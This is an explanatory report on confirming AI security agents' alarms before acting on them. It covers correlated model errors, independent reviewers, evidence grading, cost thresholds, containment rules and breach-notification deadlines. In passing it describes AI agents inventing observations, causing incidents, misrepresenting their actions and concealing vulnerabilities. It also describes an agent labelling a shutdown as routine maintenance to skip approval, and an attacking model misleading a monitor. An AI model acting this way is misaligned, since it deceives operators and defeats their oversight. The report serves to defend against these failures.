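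Researchers often express such results as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model configurations, worth about 2.6 votes, to validate labels for online shopping. It found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so asking the same model again with a different prompt adds less than asking a model from another family.

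Even leading models from different developers share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Together, the three models' votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

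Suppose a second model agrees with 64% of the triage agent's false alarms and 97% of its true ones. It is then only about 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true alarm as with a false one, so its agreement raises the chance of an intrusion from 0.8% to only 1.2%. An analyst who saw two leading models agree would probably think an intrusion much more likely than that.

Using a weaker model doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of the leading models and those of five smaller open-weight models, but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. Models that are wrong so often will frequently endorse a wrong answer by chance, so a rough calculation from these figures gives their agreement a ratio of about 1.5 as well.

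Choosing the better answer is quite different from reading logs, so the overlap in triage could be larger or smaller. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on system logs from 51 scenarios. The models often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because they were very sensitive to unusual names and large volumes of activity. If two models share that sensitivity, the second will tend to repeat the first one's false alarms.

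An operator can measure how often a second model makes the same mistakes as the agent by giving it a few hundred of the agent's past false alarms, mixed with planted incidents. The larger the share of false alarms it repeats, the weaker its agreement is as confirmation.

### Five agents and 26 shared misses

Shared errors also weaken the evidence when several agents agree that an alert is harmless. In ALERT-BENCH, the triage benchmark from Tsegai and colleagues, the five original agents missed 40%, 52%, 54%, 51% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, multiplying those rates gives about 4.1%, or nine alerts, that all five would have missed. They actually all missed 26. They also all caught 32, when independence would predict about four. Evidently, some attacks were hard and others easy for every agent.

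If responders think an alert has an even chance of belonging to an attack and all five agents clear it, that chance falls to about 12%, because all five cleared 86% of the harmless alerts and 11.6% of the attack alerts. The extra agents do help, since an all-clear from the best of the five alone would leave the chance at nearly 30%. But they help less than they would if the agents' misses were independent, which would bring the chance down to about 4.5%.

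All five agents ran on GPT-4.1, and all of them missed the same 26 alerts. AIDA, which the researchers later built on the same model, caught 23 of those alerts. It had different instructions and searched more successfully, which suggests that the model alone did not cause the misses. An operator who uses a second agent as a check should therefore choose one that investigates differently and runs on a different model.

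### What should a reviewer see?

A reviewer who starts from the agent's explanation may adopt any mistake in it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed a real attack because it accepted the attacking model's mistaken claim that the systems were simulated.

The reviewer, whether a person or another model, should receive the original alert, the agent's verdict and the records it retrieved, but not the argument that connects them. AIDA's challenger works this way. It first checks whether the facts cited for the verdict appear in the evidence. Because an ordinary program runs the searches and records the results, the agent that proposes the verdict can't add an invented result to that evidence.

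The tests of AIDA support a separate judge more clearly than a challenger. On 300 alerts, false alarms rose from one to nine when the researchers removed the judge and let the challenger decide. Removing the challenger and keeping the judge made no statistically clear difference to overall performance and cut token use by more than half. The researchers didn't test a challenger that could read the first agent's reasoning, so they haven't shown how much hiding that reasoning helps. In related work on code auditing, the separate checks that Liu and Gao tried clearly helped only one of two models.

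Hiding the agent's reasoning from a reviewer won't help if the evidence is incomplete. A reviewer who sees only the records the agent chose may reach the same wrong conclusion, as AIDA's challenger and judge did in the one attack they missed on the second recording. The challenger could ask for missing evidence but couldn't search for it. Letting the reviewer run at least a few searches of its own would be better. The agent's reasoning may contain a useful lead, so the reviewer can read it after recording an independent verdict.

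### Evidence that neither the intruder nor the agent could have written

Even a careful reviewer can be misled when the intruder has written part of the evidence. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on a simulation of a large technology company's systems. A model used as an unrestricted filter removed 90% of the false alarms it examined, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It removed more attacks when the attackers put a reassuring cover story in text they controlled. A second model reading the same text could easily make the same mistake.

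At least one source should be something that neither the intruder nor the reporting agent could have written. The agent may have invented its observations or caused the incident, so its summary and ticket don't qualify, and neither does a second agent's report based on that ticket.

The table ranks five sources by how hard it would be for the intruder or the agent to forge them.

| Rank | Source | How it could mislead | What it is best for |
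|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original record, fetched again by a fixed query | An intruder altered the log before a protected copy existed | Exposing an invented or misread observation |
| 2 | A different kind of sensor | The intruder controls both sensors | Checking that the activity happened and what followed |
| 3 | A decoy credential that nobody should use | The agent or a curious employee tried it | Confirming that there is an intruder |
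| 4 | A call to the account's owner | The owner is mistaken or lying, or the intruder supplied the phone number | Finding a harmless explanation |
| 5 | Another model reading the same logs | The intruder's text or a shared error misleads both models | Finding a faulty inference |

A person writes a fixed query in advance, and ordinary software runs it. Such a query ranks first as confirmation if each log line goes immediately to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes. Even then, the store guarantees only that nobody has altered the line. The intruder may have chosen some of the line's contents, such as the name his computer gave when it connected.

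The source that is hardest to forge doesn't always have the highest likelihood ratio. For example, if the agent invented the accountant's login, the fixed query will expose that by returning nothing. But if the login was real and harmless, the query will return the same line that caused the false alarm.

A decoy credential, such as a password left in a file that no employee needs, can have a much higher ratio. Suppose intruders try it in 10% of real intrusions, and someone else uses it in one in 10,000 false alarms. The ratio is then 1,000, so a single use raises the chance of an intrusion from 0.8% to 89%. If nobody uses the decoy, the chance falls only to about 0.7%, because most intruders don't try it. The operator should also check which session used the credential, since an agent exploring the company's files might find the password and try it.

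Canale's simulation suggests that combining evidence from different sensors can improve detection. Linking signals about connected people, machines and services raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% among those that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. The simulation assumed nearly ideal logging, so the gain in a real company may be smaller. On one real dataset with a single kind of log, the same methods detected the testers' simulated attacks only once within that limit.

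### Two sensors for missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Agreement between the command posts did not confirm the attack, because all their screens depended on the same faulty data. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, and the sensors again showed no attack.

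The United States seeks to confirm a missile attack with two sensors that rely on different physical effects, a principle called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radar on the ground detects the missile in flight. A reflection that looks like a hot engine in infrared produces no radar echo, so the two sensors are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

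The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false, partly because a real first strike would probably have used far more missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either, but it couldn't have detected missiles until they rose above its horizon. In the first few minutes, the radar would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

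A sensor on the accountant's laptop has the same limitation if it uploads its data once an hour. If it has reported nothing ten minutes after the login, that is very weak evidence of safety. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also show that two good sensors aren't enough if their data reach people through one faulty system. If a single agent summarises the data from both the laptop and the network, an analyst who reads only the summary still depends on that agent, so the analyst needs a way to look at each sensor's data directly.

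### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the control system's logs and found a login from a Russian IP address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre then reported that hackers had broken into the system and damaged the pump. The press covered the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack on an American water utility.

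Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on holiday in Russia when the utility asked him to look at some data, so he signed in from there. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody phoned him before the intelligence centre issued its report.

The log was accurate, so fetching it again would only have confirmed the login. A second analyst or a language model might well have drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. The broken pump seemed to support that conclusion, but pumps often fail for ordinary reasons, and this one failed five months after the login. A short call to Mimlitz could have explained the login.

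A phone call ranks only fourth in the table because people can lie or misremember, but it was the best check available in this case because the investigators lacked local knowledge that wasn't in the logs. An analyst should choose the check that would expose the most likely error. The fixed query can check whether the agent invented the accountant's login, and a phone call can check whether the accountant is travelling.

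### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services in NATO countries use versions of the Admiralty code, which grades a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. An analyst gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F if there is no basis for judging it. The number grades the information, from 1 if other independent sources confirm it to 5 if it is improbable, with 6 if nobody can judge it. A report can therefore be graded E1 if independent sources confirm what an unreliable source said, or A5 if a completely reliable source reports something improbable.

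For an AI agent, the letter should come from its measured record on similar alerts, including planted incidents. A newly installed model would start at F, however well its predecessor performed. The number should come from the evidence for the particular claim. The agent's stated confidence shouldn't determine either grade, since AIDA's first agent was 95% confident when it mistook an employee's mail logins for an attack.

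The analyst should also grade the agent's observations and inferences separately. In Illinois, the log was probably a B source, and the claim that Mimlitz's account had signed in from Russia deserved at least a 2. The claim that hackers had damaged the pump deserved a 4 at best, because nothing connected the login with the failure. One grade for the whole report could have made the second claim look as credible as the first.

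A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, and repeated reports can look independent when they aren't. Suppose the triage agent records its alarm in a ticket, a second agent reads the ticket and reports the same intrusion, and a manager receives both reports. The manager has only one source, because both reports rest on the triage agent's alarm. If every report lists the original records it relies on, software can detect the overlap and count the two reports as one.

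Separate grades are useful only if analysts assign them independently. But analysts often give matching grades, such as A1 or B2, because a source's reputation affects how they judge its information. A SOC could reduce this problem by using software that calculates the letter from the agent's test results and hides it until the analyst has chosen the number.

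## What should an operator require before acting on an agent's report?

An operator doesn't need to be sure that a report is true before acting on it, especially if the action is cheap. It needs acting to do more good than harm on average. Let p be the chance that the report is true and C the cost of acting on a false one. Let L be the loss that acting on a true report averts, minus the cost of the action itself. On average, acting gains pL and loses (1 − p)C. The gain is larger when:

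p > C / (C + L)

Suppose isolating the accountant's laptop from the network costs $500 in lost work if the alarm is false and prevents a loss of $50,000 if it is true. The operator should isolate the laptop if the chance of an intrusion is above about 1% (500 / 50,500). If shutting down the payment system would cost $2 million after a false alarm and prevent a loss of $5 million after a true one, the chance must be above about 29% to justify the shutdown.

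The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C, so an operator can set it without estimating either one. The operator can decide how many needless isolations it would accept to stop one real intruder. If it would accept 100, the threshold is about 1%.

The table applies both thresholds to the running example. Each row after the first adds evidence to the agent's alarm.

| Evidence | Chance of an intrusion | Isolate the laptop (needs 1.0%)? | Shut down payments (needs 28.6%)? |
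|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's alarm alone | 0.8% | No, narrowly | No |
| A second leading model agrees | 1.2% | Yes, narrowly | No |
| The accountant denies signing in | 28.8% | Yes | Yes, but only just |
| Someone has used a decoy credential | 89% | Yes | Yes |
| The accountant denies signing in, and an equally strong independent source agrees | 95% | Yes | Yes |

The alarm alone doesn't quite justify isolating the laptop, because doing so after every such alarm would lose the operator about $95 each time on average. A phone call to the accountant easily settles that decision, but leaves the decision about stopping payments almost evenly balanced. Stopping payments after her denial would gain about $15,000 on average, with millions at stake. If a denial were 49 times as likely in a real intrusion as in a false alarm, instead of 50, stopping payments would lose money on average. Nobody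 knows these numbers that precisely, so the operator should look for another source before stopping payments.

The operator must also consider the chance of the specific harm that the action would prevent. A 28.8% chance that someone has the accountant's password justifies stopping payments only if that intruder would otherwise attack the payment system. If one in five such intruders would do so, the chance of an attack on the payment system is less than 6%.

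### Which actions need which confirmation?

Few operators will do this arithmetic when a report arrives in the middle of the night, so they should turn it into a list of permitted actions beforehand. The table's last column shows what official guidance supports in each row. The guidance doesn't specify how much confirmation each action needs, so the second column is inferred from the threshold and the errors agents make.

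| Action | Confirmation needed | Who may approve it | How to undo it | What official guidance supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save logs and a copy of the machine's memory | None | Software, automatically | Delete the copies | Preserving evidence |
| Page a person | None, if the alarm meets the operator's rule for severity | Software, automatically | Tell everyone who received the page | Sending alerts to staff automatically |
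| Suspend a session for a few minutes | A fixed query finds the original record | Software, up to a set number an hour | The hold ends unless an analyst extends it | Automatic containment |
| Isolate a laptop until someone has examined it | The original record and one independent check | The analyst on duty | Reconnect it | Automatic or manual containment |
| Revoke one person's credentials | The original record and one independent check | The analyst on duty | Issue new credentials | Disabling breached accounts |
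| Stop an important service | Two independent sources, and evidence that the service is at risk | A senior manager or named deputy | Restart it and check its data | A decision by leadership |
| Tell police, regulators or customers | A person has read the original records and verified the incident | Management, through designated people | Issue a correction, though some people may not see it | Management approval for telling police and regulators |

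Most of the published support comes from Nelson and colleagues, who suggest letting security software automatically quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network, as long as responders can also choose containment measures themselves. They note that an organisation's leaders may decide on high-impact measures such as shutting down critical services.

The operator should classify an action by its consequences rather than its name. Revoking the accountant's password would interrupt her work for a morning, but revoking a password that the payment software uses would stop payments, so it belongs in the row for stopping a service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with agencies from four other countries, recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having designers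 or operators decide when an action needs human approval. If an agent could decide this, it might describe a shutdown as routine maintenance and go ahead without asking anyone.

The order of actions matters too. Turning off a machine erases its memory, which may contain the only copy of the intruder's program or keys. Isolating the machine usually preserves the memory, so an analyst who didn't have time to save it first can do so afterwards.

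Some of these approvals will be hard to get at night. Management can agree in advance that the analyst on duty may stop payments if, for example, someone uses a decoy credential on the payment system and a database sensor also records an unusually large transfer. People still make the decision, but with time to consider the consequences of stopping payments.

### What must an alarm contain?

An analyst can confirm an alarm quickly only if it includes something she can check. A useful alarm about the accountant's account might look like this.

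| Required item | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original records and where to find them | Mail server log, entry 48,213: successful sign-in to the accountant's account | An invented or misread observation |
| Times | Sign-in at 03:12 and mail forwarding at 03:22; the agent read both entries at 03:24 | Evidence from the wrong period |
| Inference | Someone else probably has her password, because forwarding began soon after a login from a new country | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the records |
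| What the agent did not check | Travel bookings, because it has no access; laptop data after 03:00, which has not arrived | A gap that might change the verdict |
| Harmless explanations | She may be travelling: not ruled out. She may have asked for forwarding: no request found | Missing local knowledge |

The times would have helped at FutureSearch, where the agent based its first explanation on records from the wrong shutdown. The analyst can see from the entry about travel that the next step is to phone the accountant.

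Ordinary software should copy the original records into the alarm, so that the agent can't alter or invent them. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that agents give the origin of key parts of their answers and that logs record which tools they used and what they retrieved. If the software can't find a record that the agent cites, it should mark the citation as failed but still deliver the alarm, because the agent may have found an intruder even if it misquoted an entry number.

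Every field in the report form should accept "none" or "not checked". Otherwise the form might lead an agent to invent an answer, as the police tip form in Philadelphia apparently did. If the alarm is urgent, the agent should send it before filling in every field and add the rest later, because the delay could do more harm than the missing details.

The agent's report should list anything the agent has already done to the affected systems. The agent at FutureSearch deleted the malicious package from the laptop after identifying it. An investigator who didn't know that might have concluded that the intruder had removed the evidence. The list should come from the command log, because an agent that caused the incident may not recognise which of its actions matter.

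### A stricter rule for all-clears

An operator can use the same threshold to decide whether to investigate an alert or close it. Suppose ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $20 and catching an intruder prevents a loss of $50,000. Investigating is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is more than about one in 2,500. In the running example, the average alert has only a one in 10,000 chance of being real before the agent looks at it, so an operator can reasonably leave most alerts to an agent.

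But that average doesn't apply to every alert. When responders thought there was a 50% chance that malware had spread to a server, the better agent's all-clear still left a 3% chance of infection, about 75 times the threshold for further investigation. The operator needs a rule that also works in such cases.

An agent should have to meet four requirements before it can record an alert as harmless. The operator should also have people check a random sample of the alerts the agent closes.

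An agent's all-clear should list every search the agent ran, with the period each search covered and the number of records it returned. The list should come from the search tool's own log. An analyst could then see that a search covering activity only up to 03:00 can't rule out a login at 03:12.

An operator should require evidence that the logs the agent searched were working. Software can write a harmless test entry to each important log every minute. If the agent's search tool can retrieve the test entries from before and after a suspicious login, the log was probably receiving data at the time. If those entries are missing, an empty search result is very weak evidence that nothing happened. This check can still miss a partial failure, such as a log that accepts test entries but has stopped recording logins.

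If an agent reports that a suspicious event has a harmless cause, the operator should require positive evidence of that cause, such as a travel booking that matches an unusual login. Finding no malware isn't enough. The evidence should also come from a source an intruder couldn't have changed. For example, an intruder who controls an accountant's mailbox may be able to add a holiday to her calendar, so the travel agency's record would be better evidence.

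An operator should require **a separate review** by a reviewer that investigates differently from the agent, tries to disprove its explanation, and can run its own searches. This doesn't necessarily require a large model. AIDA, a system Tsegai and colleagues built with a separate challenger and judge, also worked well on Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model.

Many alerts won't meet the requirement for a harmless cause because no record explains them. The operator can't investigate them all, but it shouldn't call them harmless. It could close them as "unexplained" and have software reopen them if a related alert arrives. An unexplained alert about an ordinary login might stay closed permanently, while one about an administrator's account during a known break-in should go straight to an analyst.

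Randomly checking closed alerts helps operators find those the agent closed without enough evidence. If the agent skips a necessary search on 5% of the alerts it closes, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes per alert, checking the sample would take ten hours. Reviewers should reach their own verdict before reading the agent's. Because these checks will rarely find a missed attack, the operator also needs to plant incidents to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

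Declaring a whole company clear requires broader evidence than clearing a single alert. Nelson and colleagues advise looking for signs of an incident on other potential targets as well as the machines known to be affected, and warn that a superficial search could let an incident continue elsewhere indefinitely. An agent that reports "no other machine is affected" should therefore list the machines it examined and those it could not reach.

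### What does official guidance say?

The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues supports most of these rules in general terms. It recommends considering known false positives before declaring an incident, and tuning monitoring tools until false positives and false negatives reach "acceptable levels". It leaves each organisation to decide what is acceptable, and the threshold above is one way to do that.

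The guide is less clear about how to treat an agent's report. Its rule about confirmed incidents suits a fixed detector better than an agent that infers an intrusion from several logs. Its advice to take outsiders' reports seriously doesn't cover the company's own agent. Its general instruction to review every new report would still apply.

This gap partly reflects the guide's assumptions. In his May 2026 slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that the guide "does not presume adoption of AI on defender side". He lists several roles that AI might play in an incident, including victim, deceiver and a defender's intrusion detector, and asks which real incidents would justify new guidance. The list covers an agent whose job is to watch for attacks, but it doesn't clearly cover a coding agent that comes across one, or an agent that accidentally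 causes an incident and then has to report it.

Advice on industrial systems deals more directly with false alarms. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, is for organisations whose computers control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. It advises them to learn when an AI system is likely to fail, compare its false positives with the base rate of true positives, and train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses.

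These checks matter because alarm errors could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, according to CISA, and distracted operators may then make further mistakes. CISA also warns that people who depend too much on AI may miss whatever the AI misses. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. Under this advice, an agent could still report that a pump is behaving strangely, but it shouldn't decide whether the pump is safe to run.

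The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guide on agents recommends using independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and checking critical points against multiple sources. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. These measures protect the evidence an analyst needs to check an agent's report, including a report about the agent's own conduct.

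The guide also recommends requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. The running example gives this division some support, since a second model's agreement was barely enough to justify isolating the laptop and far from enough to justify a payment shutdown. But an operator that treated the two models as independent would greatly overestimate the margin for isolating the laptop. Approval by several agents is therefore a weak safeguard unless they use different evidence.

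The guide also recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is harder to reconcile with using them as first reporters. A triage agent reads sensitive logs, and its mistakes can let an attack continue, so under a strict reading most SOCs could not use one. Two months later, in a statement on the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described agents as a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and make sure that people can review and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. An organisation could follow both pieces of advice by letting an agent raise alarms from the start while analysts keep reviewing the alerts it would have closed.

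*Cybersecurity AI Profile* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a more specific NIST document, still in preliminary draft, that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. One of its three subjects is the use of AI in cyber defence. According to a summary in the National Law Review, organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions, define who approves AI-assisted defence, and have people review AI-generated risk information before decisions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly tells government bodies to allow for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions and to document how problems reach a responsible person.

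The three completed guides agree that people should control the most consequential actions. None specifies what an agent's incident report must contain, how much evidence each response needs, or when an agent may report that nothing is wrong. The guide on agents warns that agents may misrepresent their actions or conceal vulnerabilities they find. But it treats this as a supervision problem and doesn't explain what responders should do when the agent reporting an incident may also have caused it.

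### Is confirmation too slow?

The main objection to these requirements is that an attack may be over before anyone has confirmed it. SANS, drawing on research by MIT, Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. At that speed, eight hours of human work would take about ten minutes, roughly as long as it might take to wake the accountant and question her. SANS sells security training, so it benefits when threats seem urgent, but attacks are clearly getting faster.

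In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, however, the main delay came from alerting rather than confirmation. SANS, drawing on the company's debrief, blames alerts that had the wrong severity and paged nobody. The attackers had 42 hours after taking over a production machine. A ten-minute check would have added less than half a percent to that time, while paging someone promptly could have saved most of it.

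Software can also confirm some reports in seconds, by fetching the original record or detecting the use of a decoy credential. Decoys may work particularly well against agents. SANS argues that a careful human might leave a decoy alone, but that an agent issuing thousands of commands would set it off within an hour. The defenders in the July incident said they should have had decoys in place.

When no fast check is available, the operator can choose a cheaper action. For example, software could suspend the accountant's new session for ten minutes while an analyst investigates. If a needless hold costs $50 and a justified one averts $10,000 of damage, a hold is worthwhile when the chance that it's justified exceeds about 0.5%. That chance is 0.8% based on the agent's alarm alone, so the hold is worthwhile even though a full isolation isn't. With 10,000 alerts a day, the company would suspend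 about 121 sessions. The needless holds would cost about $6,000 a day, and the justified ones would avert about $9,700 in losses on average.

The disruption a hold causes also depends on the time. At 03:12 on a Sunday, the accountant probably won't notice that her account is locked, so the analyst can extend the hold until she wakes up. During the payroll run on a Friday afternoon, the same hold could delay everyone's wages.

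Expensive actions usually justify waiting for a second check, even against a fast attacker. After the accountant's denial, the operator could shut down payments at once or first consult another source as reliable as she is. Waiting would be better unless the delay allowed more than about $4.8 million of the $5 million loss, because an immediate shutdown gains little on average and the extra check would prevent nearly all needless shutdowns. Once the chance of an attack reaches 95%, another check of the same quality isn't worth any delay, because it would rarely prevent a needless shutdown and would miss one real attack in 20.

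Once responders have confirmed a break-in, they also don't need to confirm separately that each machine or password was compromised. If there is an even chance that the intruder has a password, replacing it is worthwhile whenever the loss this would prevent is greater than the cost of a needless replacement. SANS advises practising how to replace every credential and rebuild systems, because rebuilding may be faster than investigating an automated attack. The team in SANS's account rebuilt a third of its environment.

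### When an attacker triggers the response

Fast, automatic containment gives an attacker a new way to cause harm. Many systems already lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. An agent that suspends suspicious sessions could have the same weakness on a larger scale. An attacker could lock out users by making their activity look suspicious, without breaking into their accounts.

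If a needless ten-minute hold costs $50 and a justified one averts a $10,000 loss, the policy breaks even at 200 false alarms for every true one. The running example already has about 124, so an attacker would only have to increase false alarms by just over 60% to make the holds cost more than they save.

The damage could also be much greater than the number of holds suggests. Suspending 500 sessions one at a time over several weeks would cost about $25,000, but suspending them all at nine o'clock on a Monday morning might stop the company from working. An attacker might also try to lock out the analysts who would respond to the real intrusion.

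The operator can limit the disruption from deliberately provoked alarms by capping automatic holds, perhaps at 20 an hour. When the software reaches the cap, it should stop adding holds and page a person. Without the page, an attacker could use decoys to reach the cap and then proceed unnoticed. The page should include a warning that someone may be provoking the alarms, because a sudden surge is a reason to investigate.

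The operator should exempt responders' accounts and essential services from automatic holds so that an attacker can't use the agent to disable them. Because the exemption also makes these accounts more attractive to steal, analysts should review alarms about them first, and responders should have a separate emergency account that they test regularly. Each month, the operator should add up the cost of needless holds, including those an attacker provoked, and recalculate whether the agent's alarm alone still justifies a hold.

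## When does an agent's report start a legal deadline?

An operator can decide how much evidence it needs before isolating a laptop, but the law limits how long it can take to report an incident to a regulator. Under many breach laws, that time starts when the organisation knows of the incident, so these laws have their own standard for how well confirmed an incident must be before the deadline starts. The four laws compared here don't specify whether an AI agent's report can meet that standard.

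### What starts each clock?

| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that control personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
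| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure, once its final rule is in force | Many operators of critical infrastructure | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days |

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its guidelines on breach notification that an organisation is "aware" of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may investigate briefly after the first sign of trouble, and the notification period doesn't run during that time. But the board expects organisations to have the means to find out promptly whether a breach has occurred.

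NIS2 doesn't define awareness. The preamble to a 2024 EU regulation that applies NIS2 to cloud companies and similar providers uses almost the same test, reasonable certainty after an initial assessment. The early warning is due so soon that it can contain little more than a suspicion of what happened.

CIRCIA's deadline starts at "reasonable belief", which sounds slightly easier to meet than "reasonable certainty". When CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, it expected the preliminary analysis to take hours rather than days. It also expected technical experts to form the belief, so a company couldn't postpone the deadline by waiting for its executives.

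The SEC's reporting period starts later, when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. The 72-hour limit applies unless legislators adopt the longer deadline. American banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw its disclosure rule. CISA postponed its final CIRCIA rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. Before relying on the draft, an American operator should check whether the final rule is in force and kept the draft's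 wording.

### Does an unread alarm count as knowledge?

Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. An AI agent isn't an employee, but a company that has given one an analyst's job can't easily argue that the agent's reports have no legal significance.

The best argument against counting an alarm as knowledge is that most alarms are false. An alarm with a 0.8% chance of being true, as in the running example, doesn't provide a reasonable degree of certainty. It is a reason to investigate, which is how the European board treats a first sign of trouble.

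This argument weakens as the agent's alarms become more reliable. If one alert in four were real, the same agent's alarms would be right 96% of the time. A regulator could then use the company's own test results to argue that the company was reasonably certain as soon as somebody read an alarm.

If software corroborates the alarm by recording the use of a decoy credential five minutes later, the chance of an intrusion rises from 0.8% to 89%. The company's systems would then contain strong evidence of a break-in, even if everyone who could interpret it was asleep.

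A regulator might also treat an automatic response as a sign that the company believed the report. But suspending a session for ten minutes can be worthwhile even when the chance of an intrusion is below 1%, so the suspension doesn't imply belief. The company can argue this much more convincingly if it wrote down its threshold for suspending sessions before the incident.

A company can be treated as aware of a breach before its data protection officer hears of it. In December 2020 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. Staff at Twitter's American parent company had recognised a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but because of a procedural mistake the data protection officer wasn't told until 7 January. Twitter notified the regulator the next day. The regulator found that Twitter's Irish company should have been aware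 of the breach by 3 January at the latest. Because people had already assessed that breach, the decision doesn't settle whether a report from software alone starts the deadline.

If the agent wrongly closes the alert, the company gets no warning. Its logs contain evidence of the attack, but the company would probably not be aware of it until someone reopened the case. A regulator could still ask why the company relied on the agent's decision and whether anyone had tested how often the agent missed attacks.

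### One alarm over a weekend

Suppose CIRCIA is in force and a company is subject to all four laws. At 02:00 on Saturday, its agent reports that an intruder has copied the accountant's mailbox, which contains payroll records. An analyst reads the report at 09:00 on Monday and confirms it at 15:00. The table shows the deadline under each possible starting point.

| Duty | Clock starts with the alarm | Clock starts when the analyst reads it | Clock starts when she confirms it |
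|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Sunday 02:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 15:00 |
| GDPR notice, fuller NIS2 notice and CIRCIA report | Tuesday 02:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 15:00 |
| SEC disclosure | Not started | Not started | Friday, if the company decides that afternoon that the incident is material |

The 24-hour and 72-hour clocks run through weekends. If the alarm started them, the NIS2 early warning would already be 31 hours late when the analyst opened the report. After confirming the report, she would have 11 hours left to send the GDPR notice.

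Under the GDPR and NIS2, the deadline most likely starts running when the analyst confirms the incident, because both laws allow time for an initial assessment. But she may become reasonably certain before she finishes investigating. Suppose that at 10:00 the accountant denies signing in, and at 11:30 an equally strong independent source supports the report. Using the earlier likelihood ratios, the chance of an intrusion rises to 29% at 10:00 and 95% at 11:30. A regulator could argue that the deadlines started running at 11:30, even if the analyst spent the next few hours working out what the intruder had taken. She should therefore record when the evidence became convincing as well as when she closed the investigation. The same argument applies to CIRCIA, though its deadline may start earlier because it requires only a reasonable belief.

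Saturday is the hardest starting point to defend for a typical alarm, but the company might still be faulted for the weekend delay. The report went unread for 55 of the 61 hours between the alarm and its confirmation. A regulator could accept that the company wasn't aware until Monday and still find that it lacked adequate means of detecting breaches. Under the SEC's rules, the dispute would be over whether the company discovered the incident on Saturday and therefore took too long to decide if it was material.

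### Notifying too early or too late

An operator that issues a notification for every alarm will sometimes report an attack that never happened. If the agent fabricated the evidence, the operator may frighten customers and then have to withdraw its statement.

The risk from a mistaken report is much smaller when the notice goes only to a regulator. The GDPR lets organisations supply information in stages, and under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability. An SEC disclosure is public and can move the share price, so it needs firmer evidence.

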